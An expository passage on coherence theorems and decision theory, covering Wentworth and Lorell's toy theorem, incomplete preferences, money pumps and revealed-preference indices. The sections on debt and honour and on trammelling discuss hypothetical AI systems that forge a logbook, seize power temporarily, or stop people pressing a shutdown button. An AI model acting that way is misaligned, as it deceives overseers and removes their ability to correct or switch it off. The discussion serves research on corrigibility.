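He concludes that a system acting on values that break the Bellman equation doesn't maximise any utility function over final states. This is slightly too strong, because if somebody doubled every entry for turn six, the equation would fail but the largest entry would still be the largest, so the player would make the same moves. A system's choices are a safer guide than its stored numbers to whether it maximises a utility function, and they are usually all that an observer can see.

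### The theorem and its proof

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) studies policies in a setting where time runs in steps up to a fixed end. The agent always knows the complete state of the world, each action leads to one known next state, and only the final state has utility. A policy may depend on the time as well as the state, and it is optimal if it reaches the best available final state from every starting state.

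They prove that some policies are optimal only for a constant utility function, which gives every final state the same utility. They identify exactly which policies these are.

An example from the discussion of the theorem shows the main step. A visitor can enter a building by the front door or the side door, and from either one she can go to room A or room B. Her policy is to choose A from the front door and B from the side door. If the policy is optimal, the first choice means that A is worth at least as much as B, and the second means that B is worth at least as much as A, so the two rooms have equal value.

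Suppose her policy takes her on from room A to a garden and from room B to a cellar. An optimal policy reaches the best final state available, so the value of A equals the garden's utility, and the value of B equals the cellar's. The garden and the cellar therefore have equal utility, although she never chose between them directly.

Longer cycles of trades have the same effect. If an agent always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, as in Wentworth's example, its policy can be optimal only if all three are worth the same. If we also require the agent to choose at random whenever two options tie, no assignment of values fits the policy, because the agent never chooses at random.

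The general proof uses arrows between final states. An arrow runs from F to G whenever the agent takes a step that leads it to F, but would have reached G by taking a different step and then following its usual policy. The policy is optimal for a utility function exactly when no arrow runs from a state with lower utility to one with higher utility. If there is no such arrow, the agent can't gain by changing a single step, and in this setting that means it can't gain by changing several.

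Two cases remain. If the arrows lead from every final state to every other, only a constant utility function fits. Otherwise, we group final states that lie on a common circle. Arrows between groups never form a circle, so we can rank the groups and use each group's rank as the utility of its final states. This function isn't constant, and the policy is optimal for it.

If an agent could get from any state to any other in one step but always stays where it is, it treats each state as at least as good as all the others. All the utilities must then be equal, so the agent isn't pursuing any distant outcome. A stone also never moves, but it has no other options, so there are no arrows to draw and every utility function fits it. Staying still is therefore evidence against a goal only if the agent could have moved. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) uses an immovable stone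 to make the related point that optimal behaviour looks the same as random behaviour where nothing can move.

The proof involves no bookmaker and no money, which answers the objection that nobody will actually turn up to exploit an incoherent agent. But it requires knowing what the agent would do from many starting points. A single run can never show incoherence in this setting, because an observer can give utility 1 to the state in which the run ended and 0 to all the others. For example, the theorem can't rule out that the diner wanted to end up with a mushroom slice and one penny less. To call the lost penny a waste, we must either see what the diner does from other starting points or assume that the diner would rather keep the penny.

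### Rewards along the way

The theorem depends on the rule that nothing before the end has any utility. If each step can bring a reward r of its own, the equation becomes

V(S, t) = max [r + V(S′, t + 1)].

Suppose the agent's table gives a state the value 35, but the best state the agent can reach next has a value of only 20. A reward of 15 for that step makes up the difference. An observer can add rewards in this way throughout the table, working backwards from the end, and so make any set of values satisfy the equation.

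Any policy with one fixed action in each state is also the best policy for some reward function. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) constructs such a reward by assigning 0 to the actions the policy takes and −1 to all others. Random policies are a partial exception, because no reward of this type can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. If that mixture is optimal, so is always playing rock.

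Wentworth told a reader that the theorem extends to rewards along the way if they are rare, with plenty of "empty space" between them where the reward is zero. He and Lorell compare this with electric fields. A physicist can produce any field by placing charges freely, but in the empty space away from the charges the field must obey strict laws.

Byrnes describes the same contrast in terms of behaviour. An agent that acts optimally on its preferences about the world in ten years will look like it is pursuing a goal, even to an observer who doesn't know the goal. An agent that cares only about the next five seconds, and then changes its preferences, will look much less goal-directed, and one whose preferences concern only what it is doing right now won't look goal-directed at all.

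The way the states are described can also reintroduce rewards. Suppose the visitor to the building likes walking straight ahead, and "room A by the front door" counts as a different state from "room A by the side door". Her two choices are then between different pairs of states, so they no longer conflict. Byrnes generalised the point in a comment on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, and Wentworth agreed. If the agent always starts in the same place and its possible paths branch but never rejoin, the theorem rules out no behaviour.

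This is a mathematical version of Ngo's sunburnt traveller. Byrnes thinks it matters little in practice, because different paths in the real world do lead to states that no one can tell apart by measurement. The laws of physics preserve information, so one could in principle restate a wish never to use one's little finger as a wish about the exact speeds of air molecules in 2050. But no real agent could plan with such a wish, or observer use it to predict anything.

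### Debt and honour

Byrnes raised a harder case in a comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*. Wentworth had contrasted long-term planning with the behaviour of a rock, and Byrnes replied that there are other possibilities. For example, Bob wants to get out of debt eventually, but also to act honourably along the way.

Suppose we judge Bob only by whether he is in debt in December. One year he has a job and pays off his debt, although he could have stopped paying. Another year he has lost his job and could clear the debt only by cheating a friend, so he stays in debt. He has chosen "debt-free" over "in debt" from one position and "in debt" over "debt-free" from another. By the theorem, the two outcomes must have equal utility, which puts Bob in the same class as the agent that never moves. But Bob isn't indifferent to debt, and he has wasted nothing that he values.

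We could include in the December state whether Bob has cheated anyone, but this works only if the world in December holds a reliable trace of what he did. In the discussion under *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, Byrnes considers an agent that cares what a logbook will contain at some future date. If the agent can forge the logbook, it will cheat and then falsify the entry, which Bob would not do. If nobody can forge it, the agent will behave well throughout, but then it is more natural to say that the agent cares about the history and that the logbook is a detail of how the agent works.

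Byrnes cared about such cases because he wanted an AI system that is corrigible, meaning that it doesn't resist when people switch it off or change its goals. A machine whose only preference was that humans end up in control could take power now and give it back later. Whether humans remain in control throughout depends on the whole history, as Bob's honour does. Byrnes therefore suggested a machine that evaluates each plan both by its result and by whether humans stay in control while it happens. He considered it an open problem how the machine would learn what "in control" means. He doubted that mixed preferences would make the machine useless, since people have them and still invented rocket engines.

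Bob isn't the kind of agent the theorem describes, so he doesn't refute it. His example shows that a conflict between choices counts as waste only if the agent cares only about the final state. Whether capable agents will be like this depends on how they come about, including how people train them and what competition they face.

In the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth said that his theorem needs no list of resources, only a notion of what is near and far in space and time. One reader answered that anything is an optimiser under some description of the world, so what matters is how close that description is to the ones people use. Wentworth is right that the theorem has content once the states are given. But whether Bob is coherent depends on whether the December state includes his friend, which distance in time doesn't determine.

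*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the choice of subject explicit. It first specifies a target, such as where the cheese is in a maze, and then measures how well a mouse's behaviour fits any utility function over that target, so goal-directedness becomes a matter of degree. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy leaves the subject open but favours simple utility functions, so a function that merely lists everything the agent did counts for little. Calculating her measure exactly would mean searching through all possible utility functions, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes.

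### When the agent cannot see everything

Wentworth and Lorell call their theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. Randomness is easy to add, since the value of an action can be the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes. But their theorem doesn't derive those probabilities, as Wald's theorem does from the absence of dominated policies.

Uncertainty about the present state is a much bigger problem for the proof. Suppose a prize is in room B, and visitors can learn this only from a notice at the side door. A visitor who comes in by the front door guesses wrongly and goes to room A. If she comes in by the side door, she reads the notice and goes to room B. Her choices conflict just as before, but she wants the prize both times and has made no mistake given what she knew. The proof fails here because the best action depends on what she has seen as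 well as on where she is.

Memory causes a related problem, because the agent in the toy setting remembers only what the state records. As Ngo observed, an agent that leaves a good place for a bad one and then returns may have gone to learn something, and the trip looks pointless only if we ignore its memories. But if its memories are part of the state, most paths never rejoin and the theorem rules out little. Wentworth and Lorell suggest giving the agent a memory separate from the state. They think a proof that the agent learns by Bayes' rule would need this, but they leave that proof to others.

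They only sketch what happens when an agent is nearly optimal. Suppose its policy always comes within 1 point of the best final utility available. If it makes conflicting choices between two final states, their utilities may then differ by up to 1 point rather than having to be equal. These margins add up, so if such conflicts link a hundred final states in a line, each only to its neighbours, the utilities of the first and last may differ by 99 points. An agent that makes only small mistakes can therefore have a strong preference between outcomes where the exact theorem would require indifference.

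The theorem also starts from utilities over final states, and the same reader objected that this assumes most of what a coherence theorem ought to prove. Wentworth answered that he starts with the idea of something optimising a distant part of the world and asks which policies could do it. That is a fair question, but starting there affects how we interpret the agent that never moves. Only a constant utility function fits its behaviour, so it looks indifferent between all the states. But it might keep whatever it already has because it can't rank the states, like the woman who couldn't decide between Oslo and Lisbon.

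## Incomplete preferences and agents that keep to a plan

The woman who couldn't decide between Oslo and Lisbon has a preferential gap: she neither ranks one option above the other nor counts them as equal. Preferences with gaps are incomplete, and no single utility function fits them. Thornley thinks that an agent can have such gaps and still waste nothing. If he is right, the first step of the coherence argument is false.

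### Telling a gap from a tie

Thornley distinguishes preferential gaps from indifference by checking whether a slight improvement to one option makes a person prefer it. Suppose a man can take either of two pots, each holding $10, and doesn't mind which. If somebody adds a dollar to one pot, he'll take that one, so he was indifferent between the original two. Now suppose he can have either a Fabergé egg or his long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If a dollar is added to the egg, he may well still prefer neither. In that case he has a preferential gap, because if he had been indifferent, the extra dollar would have made him prefer the egg.

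An agent who has to take something need not have complete preferences, though some people conclude that everyone's preferences must be complete. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, explains why this conclusion doesn't follow. He separates the choices that an agent's preferences permit from those they require and those the agent actually makes. If someone takes a banana when she could have had an apple, we learn that her preferences permitted the banana, but not that they ruled out the apple.

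The test relies on transitivity. If the man considered the album exactly as good as the egg, and also exactly as good as the egg with a dollar, then by transitivity the dollar would make no difference to him, but it does. So either his preferences have a gap or they aren't transitive. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) points out that the test doesn't show which, unless we already have some reason to trust transitivity more than completeness.

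Gaps that any small improvement would close make no practical difference. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson notes that if we replaced every case of indifference in a coherent agent with such a gap, the agent would be no easier to exploit. Gaps matter when they survive small changes. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell call preferences "strongly incomplete" if the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of those two.

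### Sure losses and missed gains

An agent is weakly efficient if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is strongly efficient if it never accepts a sure loss, even one its preferences permit, and never passes up a sure gain. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls the weaker property "unexploitability" and the stronger one "opportunism".

The diner with circular tastes in pizza isn't even weakly efficient. A diner who looks ahead can escape the swaps described earlier by refusing the second one, but Gustafsson has a money pump that also works on people with foresight. Suppose the diner, who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, starts with an onion slice and knows that three offers are coming:

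1. Pay a penny to keep the onion slice and hear no more offers.
2. Otherwise, swap it for pineapple and hear no more offers.
3. Otherwise, swap it for mushroom.

The diner would accept the last offer because they prefer mushroom to onion. Expecting to end up with mushroom otherwise, they would accept the pineapple, which they prefer to mushroom. Expecting to end up with pineapple otherwise, they pay the penny, because they prefer onion less a penny to pineapple. If they had refused all three offers, they would have kept both the onion slice and the penny.

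Suppose an agent's options are the egg with a dollar (A), the egg alone (A−), and the album (B). The agent prefers A to A− and has gaps between B and each of the other two. It can keep A, or give it up for a choice between B and A−. Its preferences permit it to give up A, because it doesn't prefer A to B, and then to take A−, because it doesn't prefer B to A−. If it does both, it has lost a dollar, even though it knew the whole tree of choices in advance. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this set-up in 1997, and Gustafsson calls it the single-souring money pump.

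In the single-sweetening money pump, the agent instead starts with the egg alone, and can either keep it or give it up for a choice between the album and the egg with a dollar. An agent that trades only for things it prefers will keep the egg, because it doesn't prefer the album to the egg, so it misses a free dollar.

Neither pump forces the agent to do anything. In both, it could move on and take the album with no reason for regret. Gustafsson grants that the souring pump is a poor way to make money, since the exploiter may only have swapped an album for an egg. Gaps are therefore compatible with weak efficiency. The remaining question is whether an agent can keep its gaps and also be strongly efficient.

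### Never worse than what you turned down

Thornley answers the souring pump with the rule that an agent should never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up the egg with the dollar will take the album rather than the egg alone. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

He proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against a preference. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what it will be offered, and that it can predict its later choices and allow for them. Suppose it can take X or move on to a choice between Y and Z. If it ranked both Y and Z below X, it would take X, because it could predict that moving on would leave it with something worse. So if it moves on, it ranks at most one of them below X.

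The rule could make the agent act against a preference only by forbidding Y and leaving it with Z when it prefers Y to Z. But the rule forbids Y only if the agent prefers X to Y. By transitivity, the agent would then prefer X to Z too, and we have just shown that it can't prefer X to both Y and Z. The same reasoning works for longer trees. An agent that doesn't know what is coming may still lose out, but then we can blame its ignorance rather than its preferences.

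Thornley's rule considers only the options an agent has already turned down. The agent that starts with a plain egg hasn't turned anything down yet, so the rule permits it to keep the egg and miss the dollar. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, prevents both pumps. At each step, the agent identifies which of the plans still open to it are acceptable by its preferences. It then picks any of these that it did not earlier rank below another of them.

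Petersen adapts a rule of Bradley's to decide which plans are acceptable. The agent strikes out every option that it ranks below another, then every option that it considers exactly as good as one already struck out, and so on until there are no more to strike out. Bradley's example is a teacher who knows her pupils' marks only roughly. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly better at maths and the two are close in English. She ranks Bob and Carol equal because each is clearly better at one subject. She can't rank Ann against Carol because they are close in both subjects. If she struck out only Bob, she could still choose Carol, whom she considers no better than Bob. Bradley's rule also strikes out Carol, leaving only Ann.

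Under this rule, the man with the egg and the album is also better off with a gap than with a tie. With a gap, he strikes out the plain egg and takes either the album or the egg with a dollar. If he considered the album exactly as good as each egg, he would strike out the plain egg, then the album, then the egg with the dollar, and have nothing left to choose. Luttens, van Hees and Jitendranath (2025) similarly conclude that small-improvement arguments arguably reveal a problem for rational choice only if the agent's preferences are complete. Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, his rule always leaves something to choose if and only if the agent's preferences contain no circle of "at least as good" comparisons that includes a strict preference.

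In the sweetening pump, an agent that follows Petersen's rule sees at the start that keeping the plain egg is worse than getting the egg and a dollar, so it moves on and takes either of the other prizes. In the souring pump, it may give up the egg with the dollar, but it then rejects the plain egg because it ranked the plain egg below the egg with the dollar at the start.

### What Petersen proves

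If an agent's preferences contain no circle of the kind Bradley describes, and the result of every choice is known for certain, the agent is weakly efficient even if it never looks ahead. This is because a money pump could force it to lose only if its preferences formed a circle in which at least one preference was strict.

Strong efficiency requires planning. Petersen first considers an agent that looks ahead at each step and starts an acceptable plan without considering whether it will follow through. If it follows his rule, it never ends up with something worse than another result it could have had. This also holds when chance is involved, if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. For an agent that works backwards from its predicted later choices, Petersen's rule guarantees the same result without that condition. Bradley's original rule isn't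 enough for such an agent, because it compares only the options at one step.

Like Borie's agent, the agent in the results about chance has several utility functions and prefers one plan to another only if they all agree, but it has only one set of probabilities. Petersen has therefore shown that an agent can be strongly efficient without complete preferences.

### Does the agent end up with complete preferences anyway?

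An agent might start with gaps in its preferences but, over many choices, come to behave as if it had none. Petersen calls this trammelling. Wentworth and Lorell had argued earlier that an agent with such gaps plays dominated strategies unless it fills them in.

Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't happen when the agent knows the decision tree in advance. He describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay, because its preferences permitted either plan.

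Wentworth objected that, on Petersen's account, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens at once. He had in mind a machine with a shutdown button, whose designers want it to have no preference about whether anyone presses the button. If the machine picks a plan on which the button stays unpressed, it may stop people from pressing the button, and its designers will not care that it might have picked a different plan. Wentworth wanted gaps in the machine's revealed preferences, so that it would never spend resources on getting the button pressed or keeping it unpressed.

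Petersen replied that no complete ranking predicts what the agent will do across different sets of options. If it can choose among the egg, the egg with a dollar, and the album, it may take either of the last two. If it can choose among the egg with a dollar, the album, and the album with a dollar, it may take the egg with a dollar. A complete ranking that fits the first case must rank the egg with a dollar and the album equally. The album with a dollar would then rank above both, and the agent would be certain to take it in the second case.

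Another reader objected that some complete ranking can always explain what an agent has already done, so designers could build an agent with that ranking and get the same behaviour. Petersen's example shows that incompleteness helps us predict an agent before it chooses, but does not show that the agent will ever do something on a given occasion that an agent with complete preferences would not. Wentworth's point about the single plan still holds, and Petersen agreed that permitting several plans isn't enough to make a machine safe to switch off.

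Trammelling can also occur when an agent doesn't know the whole decision tree. Suppose it trades an egg and a dollar for what it thinks is an album, then discovers that it has to choose between an egg alone and a painting. It can't compare the painting with the egg, with or without the dollar. But taking the egg alone would leave it with less than it gave up, so it has to take the painting.

Petersen proves a limit on this when no chance events are involved. If the tree grows but no new outcomes appear, the agent's choices stay as open as before. If new outcomes do appear, suppose they fall into groups, where the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same group but none in different groups. The best outcomes in each group then remain open however many choices the agent faces, so with three groups it keeps at least three options to choose freely between.

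Ordinary gaps in preferences don't divide outcomes into such groups. Someone who can't rank Oslo against Lisbon would surely choose Oslo if it came with a million pounds. Oslo with the money is then comparable with both plain Oslo and Lisbon, although those two aren't comparable with each other, so no division into groups fits. The limit applies only to gaps that no improvement can close.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, wants to train AI systems to have gaps of this kind. His systems would have preferences only between courses of events with the same time until shutdown. Such a system would have a gap between being shut down today and being shut down next week, however well either went. He proves that, given some further conditions, the system would maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is. He argues that it would then let people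 shut it down and still be useful. The proposal relies on these further conditions, since gaps alone were not enough in Wentworth's example.

### Keeping to a plan after the coin lands

A similar dispute concerns the independence axiom. The player with the switch, who preferred a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, lost pennies only because she didn't look ahead. But she can be exploited with a different offer even if she looks ahead.

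Suppose the switch is already at B and she can move it for free after the coin toss. Before the toss, she wants it to stay at B, but she knows that if the coin lands tails, she will prefer the certain $1 million at A and move the switch. So if a bystander offers to glue the switch in place for a penny, she accepts. She could have had the same 45% chance and kept the penny by leaving the switch alone.

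In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that agents could avoid such losses by making a plan and keeping to it, which he called resolute choice. A resolute player refuses the glue and doesn't touch the switch when the coin lands tails. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) states that an agent can depart from expected utility in this way and still avoid dominated strategies. The economist Mark Machina had argued in 1989 for the related view that risks an agent has already run can affect what its remaining options are worth.

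A drawback of resolute choice is that the player's decision after the toss depends on parts of the tree that she can no longer reach. She therefore can't plan by working backwards from the end, as the player of Wentworth's number game does, though she can use that method as an aid. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* also raises the question of whether people are psychologically capable of resolute choice.

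The economist Peter Hammond held that only the consequences still open to an agent should matter, so at any point in a decision tree the agent should choose as it would if the tree began there. Gustafsson accepts a similar principle, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability. This principle counts against both the resolute player and Thornley's rule. He says that once the agent has given up the egg with the dollar, that egg is a sunk cost and gives no reason to choose the album over the plain egg.

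Gustafsson uses separability to build a money pump that forces an agent with gaps to lose. The agent starts with an egg and $2, has a gap between any egg and any album in the tree below, and knows which offers are coming.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it declines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Egg and $1, no more offers | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Egg alone, no more offers | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Album and $1, no more offers | Offer 4 |
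| 4 | Album alone | Egg and $2 |

He adds a principle of caution, under which the agent avoids any step that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better. At offer 4 the agent might accept or decline. Declining offer 3 might therefore leave it with the album alone, which is worse than the album and $1, and can't leave it with anything it prefers, so it would accept offer 3. At offer 2 it would then be choosing between the egg alone and the album with $1, and might choose either. Declining offer 1 might therefore leave it with the egg alone, so it accepts offer 1 and pays a dollar to guard against its own later choices.

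One critic replied that the agent could decline every offer and keep its $2. An agent that follows Thornley's rule can be sure it will do so. By offer 4 it will have turned down the album with $1, so it won't take the album alone, and it therefore has no reason to protect itself at offer 3. Gustafsson answers that his principle of caution holds even for an agent that is certain what it will do later, and that Thornley's rule violates separability. Who is right therefore depends on whether separability is true.

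A defender of keeping to a plan might say that "an egg when I could have had an egg and $2" is a worse outcome than "an egg". This raises the old problem of how finely to describe outcomes. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference, and he argues that it's irrational to care about what one could have had.

Even if he is right about what is rational, the coherence argument depends on a prediction about what capable agents will do. Engineers could give a machine a record of the options it has turned down and a rule for using that record. The resolute player is in a harder position than the agent with incomplete preferences, because she wants to move the switch when the coin lands tails. On one version of resolute choice, which the philosopher David Gauthier set out in 1997, she has to act against what she prefers at that moment. An agent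 that follows Thornley's rule never has to do that, so the case for incomplete preferences doesn't depend on the case for giving up the independence axiom.

### A dollar that hides behind a coin

Petersen's agent never passes up a sure gain, but people can disagree about what counts as a sure gain when the options are gambles. In a case philosophers call opaque sweetening, an agent with the egg-and-album gap chooses between two gambles on a fair coin.

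| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Egg | Album |
| Sweetened | Album and $1 | Egg and $1 |

The sweetened gamble gives the same chances of an egg and an album as the plain gamble, with a dollar added to each prize. But whichever way the coin lands, the agent won't prefer the sweetened gamble's prize to the plain gamble's. Some philosophers conclude that the agent may choose the plain gamble.

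Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent should take the sweetened option. They first consider the principle that an agent may adopt now the attitude it knows it will have once it sees the coin, which doesn't hold in general. Suppose one gamble gives an egg and a dollar on heads and only an egg on tails, and another does the reverse. The agent knows it will prefer one of them once it sees how the coin landed, but it ought to be indifferent now.

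It is also risky to judge gambles by comparing their prizes one state at a time. Suppose an agent prefers one gamble to another whenever its prize is better in some state and worse in none, and ignores the states where it has a gap. Take three equally likely states and three gambles that pay, in order:

- egg and $1, album, egg;
- egg, egg and $1, album;
- album, egg, egg and $1.

The agent prefers the top gamble's prize to the middle gamble's in one state and can't compare their prizes in the other two. In the same way, the middle gamble beats the bottom one, and the bottom one beats the top one. The agent's preferences therefore form a cycle, so Gustafsson's money pump for agents with foresight works on this agent.

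An agent that merely permits itself the plain gamble avoids this circle, but it can still miss out on money. Suppose it faces the choice above and a second one, settled by the same coin, with the egg and the album swapped throughout. Taking both plain gambles gets it an egg and an album however the coin lands, and taking both sweetened gambles gets it the same plus $2. The agent can notice this only by considering the two choices together.

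Francis and Gustafsson's main argument uses a third prize, such as poison, that is worse than both the egg and the album in every way. An agent offered a fair coin flip between the egg and poison shouldn't care which one heads brings, and the same goes for the album and poison. The argument then compares four gambles over three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
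| G1 | Egg | Album | Poison |
| G2 | Poison | Album | Egg |
| G3 | Album | Poison | Egg |
| G4 | Album | Egg | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping poison with another prize, so the agent is indifferent between neighbours and, by transitivity, between G1 and G4. Both G1 and G4 give poison in state 3, and Savage's sure-thing principle, in the form that Francis and Gustafsson use, allows the agent to ignore states in which two gambles give the same prize. In the remaining two states, one gamble gives an egg and then an album, and the other gives the reverse, so the agent must be indifferent about which side of the coin gives which prize. It should therefore be willing to reverse the prizes in the plain gamble, and adding a dollar to each prize then gives a gamble it prefers to the original.

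Petersen's agent also prefers the sweetened gamble, since each of its utility functions gives it a higher expected utility. But both routes rely on something like independence, which has an awkward consequence when an agent's preferences have enough gaps. Suppose one job pays $160,000 a year with 35 days' holiday, and another is equally likely to pay $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The uncertain job averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both money and holidays in proportion to their amount will prefer the certain job. Yet they may not prefer it to either package the uncertain job could bring.

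Francis and Gustafsson accept this, because the certain job is better on average in both of the respects the person cares about. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) argues instead for giving up independence and keeping the principle that nobody should prefer one gamble to another unless at least one possible outcome of the first is better than at least one possible outcome of the second. An agent that gives up independence may need McClennen's kind of resolve to avoid paying for the glue.

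## How incoherence is measured

The coherence theorems only classify agents as coherent or incoherent, and one bad trade in ten thousand is enough to make an agent incoherent. Almost every real person, firm or program is incoherent by this standard, so researchers have tried to measure how incoherent an agent is, usually by calculating how much a trader or bookmaker could take from it.

### Afriat's theorem

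Economists often study purchases because prices show what else a shopper could have bought. If a shopper buys one basket when another costs no more, she likes her basket at least as much as the other. If the other is cheaper, she likes hers more, because otherwise she could have bought the cheaper basket and spent the difference on something extra. This assumes she would always like a little more of something, which rules out the constant utility function that fits any behaviour.

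Suppose a shopper buys coffee and tea in two different weeks.

| Week | Coffee | Tea | Cost of 4 coffees and 1 tea | Cost of 1 coffee and 4 teas | She buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £2 | £1 | £9 | £6 | 4 coffees and 1 tea |
| 2 | £1 | £2 | £6 | £9 | 1 coffee and 4 teas |

She paid £3 extra for the coffee basket in week 1 and £3 extra for the tea basket in week 2. Her choices therefore imply that she prefers each basket to the other, so her preferences form a cycle.

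In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that such circles are the only way a record of purchases can conflict with utility maximisation. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states the theorem as follows. Some continuous and strictly increasing utility function fits a finite record exactly when the record has no circle in which at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the basket chosen over it. If any such function fits, so does one in which each extra unit of a good adds no more utility than the last.

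To test a record, we look for a utility u for each basket bought, and a positive number λ for what an extra pound was worth to the shopper at the time. For every pair of purchases s and t, these must satisfy

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − amount spent at t).

For the coffee and tea, this gives u(2) ≤ u(1) − 3λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − 3λ(2). Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3(λ(1) + λ(2)), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

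If she had bought each basket in the other week, she would have spent £6 each week and couldn't have afforded the other basket, which would have cost £9. Her purchases would then fit a utility function, such as one that gives every basket the lower of its costs at the two sets of prices. Both of her baskets would get 6, and nothing else she could have bought for £6 would get more.

### Two ways to score a shopper

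In 1973 Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index. We choose a fraction e and count a basket as rejected only if it cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The index is the highest e, up to 1, at which the record passes, so a coherent shopper has an index of 1. In the example, the rejected basket cost £6 each week and the shopper spent £9. Neither comparison counts when e is below 2/3, and both count and form a circle when e is above it, so her index is 2/3.

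*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) measures how much money a trader could make from the shopper. The trader buys the tea basket in week 1 for £6 and sells it to her in week 2 for £9. He also buys the coffee basket in week 2 for £6 and sells it to her for £9 when week 1's prices return. He makes £6 from the £18 she spends, so her money pump index is 1/3. For a longer circle, we take what she spent on each basket, subtract what the next basket in the circle would have cost at the same prices, add up the differences and divide by her total spending.

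The two measures agree here, both at a third of her money, only because she could have saved the same £3 each time. Echenique and colleagues give an example in which they disagree almost completely. With one choice of numbers, a shopper makes three purchases that form a circle, spending 10 cents, 10 cents and $1. At each purchase's prices, the next basket in the circle would have cost 10 cents, 10 cents and 1 cent respectively. A trader could take 99 cents of her $1.20, but her efficiency index is a perfect 1, because shrinking her budgets even slightly breaks the circle at the two 10-cent purchases.

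Economists often take an index of 0.8 to mean that a shopper wastes 20% of her income. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) interprets the index this way, as a measure of how much of her budget she may waste. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste means spending more than necessary to reach a goal, and that it is unclear what this shopper's goal would be, since no utility function fits her choices. He also gives a record with an index of 0.8 in which the shopper could have bought the same two baskets for 35% less by swapping the dates on which she bought them.

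*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends a narrower interpretation, which is correct. If the index is 0.8, there is some utility function on which every basket better than the one she bought would have cost at least 80% as much. But the index still isn't a good way to compare people. Echenique describes two shoppers with the same two conflicting tastes. One follows a single taste in nine purchases out of ten, and the other switches every time. Both have an index of 0.8, because the index depends on the worst circle and not on how often the shopper goes wrong.

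### What a record of purchases can hide

Some records of choices could never reveal circular preferences. If a shopper's income rises while prices stay the same, and she always spends all of it, each budget contains the one before and her choices cannot conflict. The lack of conflict is then no evidence that her choices are coherent.

Echenique and colleagues studied two years of supermarket purchases by 494 households and found circular preferences in 396, with a typical money pump index of about 6% of food spending. They then simulated 494 shoppers who split the same budgets at random. On average, only three or four of these shoppers had circular preferences, so a household could pass this test without being coherent. The researchers attributed this low count partly to the benchmark, since random purchases can look very much like rational ones.

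An observer who has the wrong prices can also find waste where there is none. Suppose the shopper with the coffee and tea had a half-price coupon for coffee in week 1 and another for tea in week 2. Everything would then have cost her £1, so either basket would have cost £5 in either week, and she would have wasted nothing. Someone who saw only the shelf prices would still give her an index of 2/3. The supermarket records had this problem, and errors as large as the coupon discounts could account for every violation that Echenique and colleagues found. Their test is conservative about rejecting rationality, but even if the errors had been a fifth of that size, it would have rejected rationality in only about 5% of cases.

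Goods sold only in whole units cause a similar problem, as Dziewulski and colleagues note. Suppose a child has £3 to spend each week and likes a toy car and a toy boat equally. The car costs £3 and the boat £2 in the first week, and the prices swap in the second. If the child can't use the leftover pound, buying the car and then the boat is sensible, but it gives an index of 2/3. If the child could spend the pound on sweets sold by weight, buying the more expensive toy would be a mistake.

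### Consistency and household wealth

Experimenters can avoid many of these problems by setting the prices themselves. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a large experiment in the Netherlands. Each subject decided 25 times how to split tokens between a blue and a red account, knowing that the two accounts were equally likely to be the one that paid out. Each time, a computer drew a new budget line at random. If the line ran from 100 blue tokens to 50 red ones, for example, each red token cost two blue ones. The lines crossed in many places, which gave subjects many chances to contradict themselves.

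Choi and colleagues found that subjects whose consistency score was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, after controlling for current income, education and family structure. The difference changed little when they also controlled for past income, risk tolerance and personality. They also report that people with higher incomes and more education were more consistent, as were men and younger subjects.

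We can't conclude that inconsistency caused the less consistent subjects to lose money. Nobody outside the laboratory was exploiting their inconsistent choices to take their money, and a habit of thinking carefully could produce both consistent choices and larger savings.

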